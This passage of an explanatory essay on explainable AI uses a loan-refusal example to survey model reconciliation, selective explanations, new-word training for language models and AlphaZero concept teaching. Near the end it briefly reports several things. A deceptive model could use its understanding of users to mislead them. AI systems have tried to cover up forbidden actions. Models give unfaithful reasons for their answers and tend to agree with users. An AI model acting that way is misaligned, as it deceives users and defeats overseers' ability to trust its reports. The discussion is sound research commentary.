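In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for an explanation usually judged correctly. But all the explanations were map corrections, so the study does not show that these work better than other kinds. The researchers had also supplied the commander's map and knew exactly what was wrong with it, so they did not have to find out what the user misunderstood, which is the hardest part of the problem.

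The robot could instead have taken the route the commander expected, which would have needed no explanation. Such routes had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's best routes. Similarly, a bank could count only 12 months, as its customers expect, but it would then be changing its lending policy to avoid giving an explanation.

### When the explainer does not know what the user believes

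A bank rarely knows what an applicant believes about its formula. The 2017 method assumes that the system has the user's mental model in the same format as its own model, and that the user can reason as well as the system. An applicant who knows the 24-month rule but miscounts the months cannot follow the explanation.

One solution is to give an explanation that covers several possible beliefs at once. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a 2018 extension that produces explanations that work for every mental model the user might have. An applicant who expected approval might think the bank counts only the last 12 months, or that it ignores a single missed payment. Both beliefs lead to a score of 6, and one sentence corrects both: "We take off 3 points for each payment missed in the last 24 months."

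The bank could also say, "The payment you missed 14 months ago still counts." This is just as short and explains the refusal just as well, but it does not tell the applicant when the payment will stop counting. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that there can be several smallest corrections and reports that users value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory, so counting corrections is not enough to choose between them.

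Another solution does not require the system to guess what the user believes. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the user asks why the system did not do something else, and the system adds that suggestion to the problem as a condition. The applicant could ask what would happen if the bank counted only 12 months, and the bank would recalculate and get 6. However, the applicant has to think of the right question.

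A question can also reveal the belief behind it. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, use this in a robot arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. When a user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model picks out the object and the action in the question and compares them with the robot's records. It checks in turn:

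1. whether the robot knows this kind of object at all
2. whether the robot could in fact carry out the action now
3. whether the robot has detected the object in the room
4. whether some condition blocks the action, or the robot never learned it.

The robot uses the first mismatch as its explanation, so it does not need a complete model of the user. A bank's chatbot could do something similar. If an applicant asks, "Why did you refuse me when I've paid everything on time this year?", the question suggests that they think older payments do not count. Language models may also build up a picture of the user over a whole conversation.

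Besch and colleagues also let the user correct the robot. If the robot explains that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the system changes its record. The original method always moves the user's model towards the system's, even if the user is right. A bank could not change its records just because an applicant told it to, but it should at least be able to find out from the conversation that it has recorded a payment wrongly.

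*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise proposes that person and robot fill gaps in each other's knowledge by talking. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a planned experiment that would measure how accurate the person's and the robot's mental models are and, separately, how well they agree. Separate measurements are needed because two parties can agree and both be wrong, as when a customer and a bank both mistakenly believe that the customer missed a payment.

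### Searching for something both sides know

Model reconciliation assumes that the user will understand the correction. An applicant who has never heard of a scoring formula would get nothing from the 24-month rule until somebody connected it to something they already knew. In *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) treat explanation as a search for such a connection and argue that the search can fail even if both sides are honest, motivated and able to communicate perfectly.

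The model represents the explainer's knowledge as a network of concepts, with links between those that fit together. The network contains N_R concepts, including the one that needs explaining. The user already knows N_K of the others, but neither side knows which. At each step the explainer tries one concept. If the user knows it, the explainer can build a chain of links from it to the concept that needs explaining, and the explanation succeeds.

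Truong and colleagues first assume that every concept links directly to every other, so that any shared concept will do. The expected number of steps is then

N_R / (N_K + 1)

To see why, imagine the explainer writing the other N_R − 1 concepts on cards and shuffling them. The N_K shared cards divide the N_R − 1 − N_K unshared ones into N_K + 1 groups: those before the first shared card, those between shared cards, and those after the last. On average, the groups are the same size. To reach the first shared card, the explainer turns over the first group and then one more card, which takes an average of (N_R − 1 − N_K) / (N_K + 1) + 1 steps. This simplifies to the formula above.

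If the explainer has 100 concepts and the user shares 4 of them, an explanation takes 100 / 5 = 20 steps on average. If the user shares 19, it takes 100 / 20 = 5. The first few shared concepts save the most steps, so explanations take by far the most steps for users who know very little about the subject.

Each attempt at an explanation also takes time, and the explainer doesn't know how many concepts the user shares. Suppose every number from none to all of them seems equally likely. The first attempt then has a 1 in 2 chance of success. Each failure suggests that they share fewer concepts than they hoped, so the chance falls to 1 in 3 for the second attempt and 1 in 4 for the third. If success is worth 10 minutes of their time and an attempt takes 3 minutes, the first attempt is worth 5 minutes on average and the second 3.3, but the third is worth only 2.5, less than the 3 minutes it takes.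 They should therefore give up after two failures, even though they may well share some concepts. The user must then either reject the AI's answer or accept it on trust.

Truong and colleagues find that explainers who are confident about the overlap should continue for longer. Their stopping rule, which compares the value of the next attempt with the time it takes, can still make such explainers give up too soon. Suppose the explainer knows that the user shares exactly one of three remaining concepts, that finding it is worth 10 minutes, and that each attempt takes 4 minutes. The first attempt has a one in three chance of success, so it is worth only 10 / 3 = 3.3 minutes, and an explainer following the rule would not start. But searching until the shared concept is found is certain to succeed and takes two attempts on average, or 8 minutes, which is less than the 10 minutes it is worth.

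The paper describes its assumptions as favourable to explanation. In real networks, most concepts have only a few links, which makes the search harder. Real users may also reject a long chain, while the model's user accepts any chain. But the paper also assumes that the explainer tries concepts blindly and the user only responds to them, which makes explanation look harder than it is. A bank clerk would start with things nearly everyone knows, such as dates and bills, and could ask what the applicant had expected.

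Truong and colleagues also conclude that more knowledgeable systems are harder to explain, because N_R is larger. This holds only if the number of shared concepts stays the same. A system with 200 concepts that shares 39 of them with the user needs 200 / 40 = 5 steps, the same as the system with 100 concepts and 19 shared ones. Language models learn from human writing, so they may share more concepts with users as they learn more.

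The model does explain why an expert can fail to make an intelligent listener understand. In an example from Truong and colleagues, an engineer has to explain a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees, to a doctor during a clinical consultation. The engineer could start with why people seek second opinions, which doctors already know, but may not think of it in time. This supports preparing such starting points in advance, but it is much weaker support for the claim that trust is inevitable, because the paper contains no data on real explanations.

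### Showing what users consider relevant

If a list of causes is too long for the user, the explainer could keep only those the user thinks should matter. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with an AI that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The ordinary explanation highlighted the ten words the attribution method LIME scored as most influential. In the selective version, a second model predicted which of those words people would consider relevant, and the display greyed out the rest.

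In the first study, 118 people judged 20 reviews with the AI's help. Some first told the system which words they considered relevant in ten other reviews. The selective explanations made people feel they understood the AI better, but their judgements were no more accurate, and they found the task more demanding.

In the second study, with 161 people, the system used the majority opinion of earlier participants, so nobody had to provide their own. On randomly chosen reviews, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8%. Overreliance fell from 44.4% to 31.5%, so people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. But on the 20 reviews from the first study, there was again no significant improvement. Lai and colleagues attribute this to that set of reviews, because most of the mistakes in the first study came from two of them.

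The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The AI normally got 85% of reviews right, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was wrong half the time. If people accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, their accuracy on the usual mix of reviews would rise from about 88% to 91%.

It is also doubtful that the participants understood the AI better, although they felt they did. When the AI was wrong, it had often relied on words like "this" and "to", which give no information about a film. Greying them out left more words that pointed to the correct answer, so people could judge the review better for themselves. But those words were part of the reason for the AI's mistake. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that playing them down could make the explanation less faithful to how the AI decided. They greyed the words out instead of hiding them so that users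 could still see what the AI had used.

The same filter would be harmful in the loan case. An applicant who thinks only the last 12 months count would mark a 14-month-old missed payment as irrelevant, and the bank's letter would grey out the reason for the refusal. Model reconciliation would pick out that payment, because it selects facts that correct the user's mistakes. Lai and colleagues suggest that a system could also select causes the user would find surprising or could change, but they tested only relevance. Relevance suits someone who knows the task well and has to check the AI's answer, while surprise is the better criterion for an applicant who can't see how the bank reached its decision.

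Later work suggests that no single style of explanation suits everyone. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025) compared six styles of explanation in written scenarios, including a refused loan. Some gave all the causes, while others gave only a few and compared the person with someone else or with their own past. The comparisons were not the most popular or the easiest to understand overall, and people's ratings varied with the situation and with their own characteristics. The researchers propose that a short explanation is a gamble that succeeds if the chosen causes match what the person already believes. But such a match makes an explanation more satisfying even if the belief is false, and the study measured people's ratings rather than what they learned.

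### Using comparisons people can perceive

Some inputs are hard to describe in words. *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process* (Zhang and Lim, 2021) presents RexNet, an AI that recognises emotions in speech. Explanations of such systems usually highlight parts of a spectrogram, a picture of sound frequencies over time, which few people can read.

Zhang and Lim instead followed a psychological account of perception, in which people select part of what they sense, organise it into meaningful cues, and interpret those cues by comparing them with things they remember. RexNet has a type of explanation for each stage:

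- It highlights the moments in the recording that mattered most.
- It describes the voice in terms of familiar cues, such as loudness, average pitch and speaking rate.
- It produces an artificial version of the recording with a different emotion, so that the user can hear, for example, how the same sentence would sound if the speaker were sad instead of angry, and it shows which cues differ.

Zhang and Lim left out cues that most people could not relate to, such as formant frequency, and gave others simpler names. "High-frequency energy", for example, became "shrillness". They also used a screening test to check that people understood the cues.

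In interviews and a controlled experiment, the artificial recordings helped people, and adding the cues helped further. Highlighting the important moments did not help. This fits the objection to bare attributions, since highlighting a moment doesn't show people what to listen for in it.

The cues partly explain RexNet's final prediction, because RexNet uses the differences between them when making that prediction. But it also uses an initial estimate that it makes directly from the sound. And designing a network in stages that resemble human perception does not show that it recognizes anger the way people do.

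The method depends on abilities people already have. Nearly everyone can hear that a voice is angry, so they can judge whether a comparison is reasonable. Nobody has a similar sense of whether a stranger will repay a loan. A bank can still compare two applications, but it has to state the rule that makes the difference between them matter.

### Explaining in both directions

So far, the explainer has mostly worked out in advance what the user knows, but in everyday conversation people find out as they go. Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, call this co-construction, because both people build the explanation. Each monitors how well the other is following and adjusts what they say and how much support they give. Educators call this kind of support scaffolding.

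The kind of understanding an explanation builds depends on what the listener needs. Buschmeier and colleagues distinguish comprehension, which is knowing that something is so, from enabledness, which is knowing how to do something. Each can be shallow or deep. Their example is a short program that prints a song counting down from 99 bottles. Someone with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song, and someone with deep comprehension notices that it will print "1 bottles" near the end. Shallow enabledness is enough to make the song start at 77, but correcting the grammar takes deep enabledness.

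An applicant with shallow comprehension knows that the missed payment caused the loan refusal. One with deep comprehension would also know how the window works and how the missed payment combines with income and debt. An applicant could have shallow enabledness without either kind of comprehension if the bank only told them to apply again in ten months. If they then took on more debt, they would not be able to work out whether the advice still held.

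Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, similarly distinguish two kinds of mental model. A functional model is enough to use something, such as knowing that a switch turns on a light. A structural model includes how it works, such as knowing that the switch closes a circuit, so it also helps with other circuits. Sokol and Flach recommend matching the explanation to the purpose, since many people only want to turn on the light.

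Generative AI makes this kind of conversation easier to automate. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, propose systems that adapt their explanations to the user's background and answer follow-up questions. To develop the proposal, they drew on existing theory, observed and interviewed six nursing staff in German home care, and interviewed six AI experts. The nursing staff had different qualifications and first languages, so one standard text would not have suited them all.

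Such a system would give a nurse the medical reasons for a recommended dose, whereas ordinary explainable AI would list how much age and kidney function contributed to it. The nurse may well prefer the medical reasons, but they justify the dose without necessarily describing how the model produced it. The system could give good medical reasons even if the model's output depended on other factors. Meske and colleagues accept that explanations must stay faithful, and allow their method to be combined with others that describe the model. They illustrate their principles with mock-up screens.

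The case for co-construction rests mainly on how people explain things to each other. Buschmeier and colleagues' article is conceptual, and neither the article nor Meske and colleagues' proposal tests whether users understand an AI better after building the explanation with it.

### Finding out what a user knows

All these proposals need some information about the user, which researchers have long found difficult to get. *A Tale of Two Models* (2025) lists interviews, drawing diagrams and thinking aloud as ways to study mental models, and quotes two specialists who call this a "difficult, elusive, slippery task". A bank cannot interview every applicant for an hour, but it can borrow from these methods.

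The most useful question is probably what score the applicant expected and why. An answer like "I thought I'd get 6, because I haven't missed a payment this year" reveals the mistake. Asking whether they understand the formula would reveal much less, since someone who is sure that the bank counts 12 months will say yes. A better check would be to ask the applicant to predict the score if they had missed the payment 30 months ago, and then 20 months ago. Someone who knows the rule would answer 6 and 3, while someone with the 12-month belief would answer 6 both times.

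Many people find it hard to describe their beliefs without help. In Lai and colleagues' first study, participants who named relevant words themselves came up with 11 on average, while those who could agree or disagree with each word the AI had highlighted approved 52. The first group also named mostly positive words, so the system had little information about what they considered relevant in a bad review. A bank may therefore learn more by showing applicants its three rules and asking which one surprises them.

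This method has problems. Lai and colleagues found that people often rejected a word because it pointed away from the correct answer, even if it was relevant. An applicant might also say that income should not be on the list because it did not cause the refusal. People also learn the rules by being shown them, so the bank will not find out exactly what they believed before. An applicant who now understands the refusal is unlikely to mind this.

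A bank that has to send a letter without first asking the customer anything can use what it has learned from other customers. Lai and colleagues' second study suggests that the opinions of similar people can be good enough, at least in a task where most people agree. If many callers think the window is 12 months, the standard letter should say that it is 24.

### When the user's beliefs are wrong

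Knowledge that helps users in one task can mislead them in another. Lai and colleagues think their filter worked because nearly everyone can tell a good review from a bad one, and they doubt it would work with people who know little about the task. Even in their first study, the filter greyed out words including "best" and "like" for people who had named their own words, and this group tended to be the least accurate, although the difference was not statistically significant. Xuan and colleagues found that the credit-card applicants they interviewed often filled gaps in correct explanations with wrong assumptions.

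New facts do not necessarily replace old beliefs. Truong and colleagues suggest that people can keep contradictory beliefs in separate parts of their knowledge. In their example, a climate scientist explains global warming to a sceptic using scientific ideas they share, and the sceptic accepts the explanation but keeps the old beliefs. Similarly, the applicant might accept that the bank counts 24 months and still tell a friend that lenders only look at the past year.

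The most serious problem arises when a false belief leads to the right prediction. A third applicant with the same figures thinks that one missed payment rules a person out for good, and so expects the refusal. The decision already follows from their mental model, so by the definition of model reconciliation no correction is needed. If they ask for an explanation anyway, "because of your missed payment" is true, easy to understand and consistent with everything they believe. But it also reinforces their false belief, and they may never apply again, even though their score will rise to 6 in ten months if nothing else changes.

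When the robot's route was already the best one on their own map, people in the search-and-rescue study still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The researchers attributed this to caution and to the effort of checking a route. A user who expected the decision may still need an explanation.

The bank can reduce the danger by choosing corrections that also help the user make correct predictions next time. For all three applicants, that means stating how long a missed payment counts, even if they did not ask. The bank should also name the common mistake, since Xuan and colleagues found that users did better when the system first told them why their conclusion did not follow. The letter could say, "A missed payment does not count against you permanently. We count it for 24 months, so yours will stop affecting your score in about ten months."

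## Teaching the user concepts the model has and people lack

An explanation in familiar terms works only if those terms fit what the model does. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, surprised the champion Lee Sedol and the commentators with move 37 of their second game. The move was exceptionally strong, and people still argue about the idea behind it.

The bank could run into the same problem. Suppose it replaces its formula with a neural network that reads applicants' bank statements, and the network refuses people whose payments follow a certain pattern of dates and amounts. Lenders have no word for this pattern, so the bank calls it "erratic spending" in its refusal letters. To check the label, the bank asks its loan officers to look for erratic spending in 20 new statements. The officers and the network each pick out 10, but only 6 are the same, so their answers differ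 on 8 of the 20. An applicant who reads "erratic spending" and starts to spend more steadily could easily be refused again.

### New words for people and machines

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, so some concepts belong to both, some only to people and some only to machines. It proposes that people and machines should share new words for the concepts that people lack.

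Even when people and a model seem to share a concept, their versions may differ in the details. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give the network's version of sentiment its own name, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human one. A familiar label such as "erratic spending" instead makes people think they already understand the pattern.

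A useful word also needs the right level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would almost never apply again, while "thing" applies to everything and so conveys very little. Hewitt and colleagues think a full account of a network's mechanisms is too detailed, and tests of its behaviour alone are too general.

In the original loan formula, a useful word would cover everyone who would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment, which means anyone with a missed payment and a score of at least 1 but below 4. The bank could use the word often, and the people it covers would learn that waiting may help. A word for people with an income of €40,000, one missed payment and €20,000 of debt would be too detailed, and "risky" would be too broad because it would cover every refusal.

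Hewitt and colleagues make a weaker argument than their paper's title suggests. They accept that it may be possible to describe any concept in existing words, although the description could be long and cumbersome. They want new words mainly because short words are easier to use and combine, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse". This matters to people who discuss a concept every day, but an applicant who reads one letter may be better off with the long description.

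### Training a new word into a model

A language model represents each word, or part of a word, by a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues add a word in three steps:

1. They add the new word to the model's vocabulary and give it the embedding of an existing word as a starting point.
2. They write prompts that contain the new word, and pair each prompt with a "chosen" answer that shows the intended meaning and a "rejected" answer that does not.
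3. They adjust the new embedding to make the chosen answers more likely. Everything else in the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt leaves the word out.

To measure progress, let c be the change in the logarithm of the chosen answer's probability since training began, and let r be the same change for the rejected answer. Training makes the average of this quantity as small as possible:

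Loss = −log σ(β(c − r)) − log σ(βc)

Here σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and β is a constant set to 0.2. The first term depends only on the gap between the two answers, c − r, and shrinks as the gap grows. It therefore has the same value for c = −1 and r = −3 as for c = 1 and r = −1. In early experiments without the second term, both answers became less likely and the model's writing deteriorated. The second term prevents this because it shrinks only when c rises.

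The first experiments used Gemma 2B, a small Google model. In one, the new word replaced "Ensure" in instructions to write 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma's answers never met these limits with "Ensure", but met them much more often with the new word.

Another new word was used to request varied answers. In the test, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 69% chance of finding the right number within ten guesses. Gemma strongly favoured 5 and 7, so it had only about a 20% chance even with 100 guesses. Adding the new word made its guesses much more varied and sharply raised its chance of success.

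Training both words taught a model a human concept, which helps people control the model but explains nothing to them. A third experiment started from the model's own concept instead. Gemma answered each of 50 requests seven times and rated its answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the highest- and lowest-rated answers to train a word for what Gemma rates as good. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was "extremely" good in this sense, but refused and warned about hazardous ingredients when asked for one that was "extremely not" good.

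Gemma had often given refusals its lowest ratings, so the word revealed something about its standards. The effect was modest, with ratings averaging 3.8 for "extremely good" answers and 3.2 for the opposite. The researchers also had to read the answers to work out what the word meant.

### Asking the model what its new word means

A follow-up tried a more direct way to find out. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, refusals and single-sentence answers, in a newer Gemma model. They measured how far each word moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples:

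Gap closed = (result with the word − usual result) ÷ (result in the examples − usual result)

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap, so answers shrank to about two sentences. Across all seven words, the average share of the gap closed was 92%.

The researchers then asked Gemma to define the words. Though it had never seen definitions of them, it described the word for incorrect answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers tested each description by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. Descriptions that another model compiled from Gemma's answers to 12 questions closed 83% of the gap on average, while the best one-word synonyms closed only 39%.

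Some of the synonyms worked on the model but would have confused a person. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word for single-sentence answers. Requests for "a lack answer" cut its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and also shortened those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. Their test measures only a description's effect on the model, so a description can pass and still teach the user nothing.

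New words were most useful for a concept that was hard to convey in other ways. The model learned one word for short answers and another for answers to which Gemini, a stronger model, would give a high probability. The alternative to each word was a prompt with five examples of the concept. For short answers, the examples succeeded 92% of the time and the word 74%. For answers with a high probability under Gemini, the word succeeded 67% of the time and the examples 28%.

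Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared new words with ordinary written instructions in another small model, Mistral 7B. Both methods closed about 95% of the gap for short answers. For answers aimed at schoolchildren, instructions closed 86% and the new word 69%. With both new words in one prompt, the 69% fell to 23%, so new words may not combine as easily as ordinary ones.

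In the Google DeepMind experiments, the model could respond to a new word but could not write it. The method in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also trains the numbers a model uses to produce the word, which it would need in order to use the word in an explanation. But these experiments all measured what models did with new words, and a model's concept can't help users until they learn it too.

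### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn such concepts comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for ideas that AlphaZero uses and human players do not. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

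The researchers looked for concepts in four stages:

1. **Positions.** They took two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, and collected positions in which the two disagreed about the best move. These positions were likely to involve complex ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training.
2. **Concepts.** For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with worse ones it had considered. They searched for a list of weights, most of them zero, that gave the network's activations a higher total along the chosen continuation. For example, if the activations are (5, 2, 7) for the chosen continuation and (3, 2, 8) for a rejected one, the weights (1, 0, 0) give totals of 5 and 3. If AlphaZero's plan was to avoid something, the chosen continuation had to have the lower total.
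3. **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
4. **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each remaining concept from patterns in the network's activations, first for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and then for as many from human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed another 27.1%.

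Of 1,000 candidate concepts, about 24 would pass the third stage and 17 or 18 the fourth. Each can be used to answer a contrastive question, because it distinguishes the continuation AlphaZero chose from one it could have chosen instead.

The novelty test is weaker than it sounds because it measures what AlphaZero's network detects in human games, not what the players know. A grandmaster may know an idea that rarely comes up in play, and the test could still count it as new. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that novelty is partly subjective, since a new concept may be closely related to several old ones.

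### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names the four grandmasters who took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four have won world championship titles.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They never received a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published results do not show which grandmaster got which score.

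| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster made a natural bishop move. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, provoking the opponent to attack it with a pawn, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, so AlphaZero could give up its queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together, and still come out ahead. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first and two afterwards.

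Another concept involved valuing space on the board above extra pieces. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles and understood the general plan but not its finer points. The same grandmaster later rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle. Schut and colleagues suggest that players' habits get in the way. Several grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. AlphaZero's ideas also may not always suit human players, because it assumes perfect play and their opponents tire and make mistakes.

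The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how much chance could shift the average) of 0.12. But scores rose in eight cases, stayed the same in three and fell in two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, which implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is probably real, but less certain than the paper suggests.

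It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues accept that the exercise may have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves in general. The researchers had checked for this with the AI student by training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned much less, but they did not run the same comparison with the grandmasters.

The study by Schut and colleagues shows that people may be able to learn a concept without a word for it. They warn that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept sound like an old one, so they used examples instead. This worked with people who had spent their lives learning from chess positions, but most users are not experts in the model's subject.

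Chess also shows that people and machines can share many concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports detecting many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, even though it had never seen a human game. A language model should be even more likely to share people's concepts, because it learns from human writing.

### Choosing what a learner can reach

Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters partly because of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of the zone of proximal development, which covers what a learner cannot yet do alone but can do with help from a teacher or a more capable peer. AlphaZero's queen sacrifice falls within this zone for a grandmaster. A beginner who doesn't know what a queen is worth would not see why the sacrifice is surprising.

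The zone is different for every user. A loan applicant who can already work out 8 − 3 − 2 learns nothing from seeing the sum again, but one sentence is enough to teach them the 24-month rule. They probably couldn't follow a lecture on the layers of a neural network. The explainer has to find out what the user knows, as in the knowledge-network model.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should help the user to understand it over a conversation of several turns. The model itself finds out what the user knows and uses this to choose its explanations, and the user in turn forms a better mental model of it. It also takes the initiative, for example by clearing up a confusion the user has not mentioned. Co-construction involves similar exchanges, but in agentic interpretability the model is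 explaining itself.

Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, so it introduces a new concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles that are slightly too hard for the player, and answers questions about them. The paper reports no experiment with users.

### The limits of learning from the model

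Kim and colleagues acknowledge several limits, including that the method needs a cooperative model. A deceptive model could use its understanding of the user to mislead them more effectively. They wrote in June 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception. That observation is harder to rely on now that Anthropic's interpretability team has described AI systems that tried to cover up forbidden actions.

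One proposal is to question a suspect model while researchers change its internal activity, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. The model's answers would then have to stay consistent with what the researchers can see. But a user who sees only the conversation cannot make this check.

The method also gives up completeness, because a conversation covers only what the user and the model happen to discuss and can miss an important behaviour. For safety-critical work, Kim and colleagues recommend methods that inspect the model directly.

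This method is hard to evaluate because the user's replies are part of it. Two applicants who ask the same chatbot about the same refusal will get different explanations once their follow-up questions differ, so it is hard to tell whether a better result came from the chatbot or the person asking. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) raises the same objection and adds that a model's fluent reasons may not reflect the computation behind its answer. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of users in early tests, and checking whether real users can predict what the model will do in new cases.

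Models often cannot explain why they behave as they do. Kim and colleagues compare them to native speakers, who form correct sentences but struggle to state the rules of grammar. Kim and colleagues hope the user and the model can work out the reasons together. This may produce good hypotheses, but someone still has to test them on the model.

### When familiar words are enough

In the experiments with new words, plain instructions did as well as a new word or better where people already had a good description, as with short or child-friendly answers. That is a good reason to try familiar words first. If "erratic spending" fits badly, a bank should look for a more accurate description before it invents a term. For example, "large payments in the week before payday" may be clumsy, but an applicant can understand it at once.

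If no short description fits a concept, whether to teach it depends on how often the user will meet it. Suppose the bank calls the pattern "K" and shows its loan officers 30 statements that have it and 30 that do not. If they then agree with the network on 17 of 20 new statements, up from 12 with the old label, the training is worthwhile because they handle such cases every week. They learn what "K" means from the examples, and the name helps them discuss it.

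An applicant only needs to understand one refusal and has no reason to study 60 statements. Giving "pattern K" as the reason would be worse than "erratic spending" in one respect, because the applicant would learn nothing from it. The bank could also use the technical term to hide a questionable rule. It should describe the pattern as accurately as it can, even if this takes a paragraph, and point to the payments in the applicant's own statement that triggered it. If it has to use a rough comparison, it should state where the comparison fails, a concern Feynman had about comparing magnetic force to rubber bands.

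Conversation with a chatbot suits users who want to learn more than they could from a single letter and who can test what they learn. A loan officer can check the chatbot's explanation of pattern K against the network's next 20 decisions. An applicant usually sees only one decision, so the bank has to check the explanation before the chatbot gives it to them.

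## Checking that an explanation in plain words is true of the model

Suppose the bank lets its chatbot write the refusal letter from the application form. The form shows that the applicant started their current job three months ago, and the chatbot writes, "We refused your application because you recently changed jobs." This explanation is false because the loan formula has no term for employment, though it sounds reasonable because many lenders care about steady employment. If someone at the bank changes the start date to five years ago and runs the application again, the score is still 3. Removing the missed payment raises it to 6.

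The letter would convince the applicant, so it is plausible, but it is not faithful because it misstates what caused the refusal. An applicant who believed it might stay in the job for a year to look reliable and borrow more in the meantime.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a wrong answer can also come with a faithful explanation. The classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf relied on the snow. If its explanation had cited the snow, anyone who knows animals could have objected, whereas a false explanation citing the muzzle would have gone unchallenged.

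### Why a model's own account needs checking

A self-explanation is a model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. Language models produce these on request in everyday language, so they are a likely source of letters like the one about the job.

Herrewijnen and colleagues call self-explanations highly plausible and questionably faithful. Language models learn to write coherent, helpful text and tend to agree with their users, so their explanations often match what users already believe. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer was wrong.

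A model's explanation of its decision may be wrong because the model writes it like any other text, with no record of its computation to draw on. The explanation could still be correct, since whatever led to the answer may also influence the explanation, but nothing guarantees this. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, and the explanation then explains a different decision from the one the user asked about.

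Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can affect the answer because the model reads it as it continues writing. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted sentences into the reasoning of three models. In one example, the models were listing the greatest scientists of the 20th century, and the inserted text gave a reason to leave out Einstein. The models usually followed such reasons, but when the researchers asked about the missing item, they often gave unrelated ones, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. An explanation that a user requests afterwards can therefore be less faithful than the reasoning the model wrote first.

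### Planting a hint

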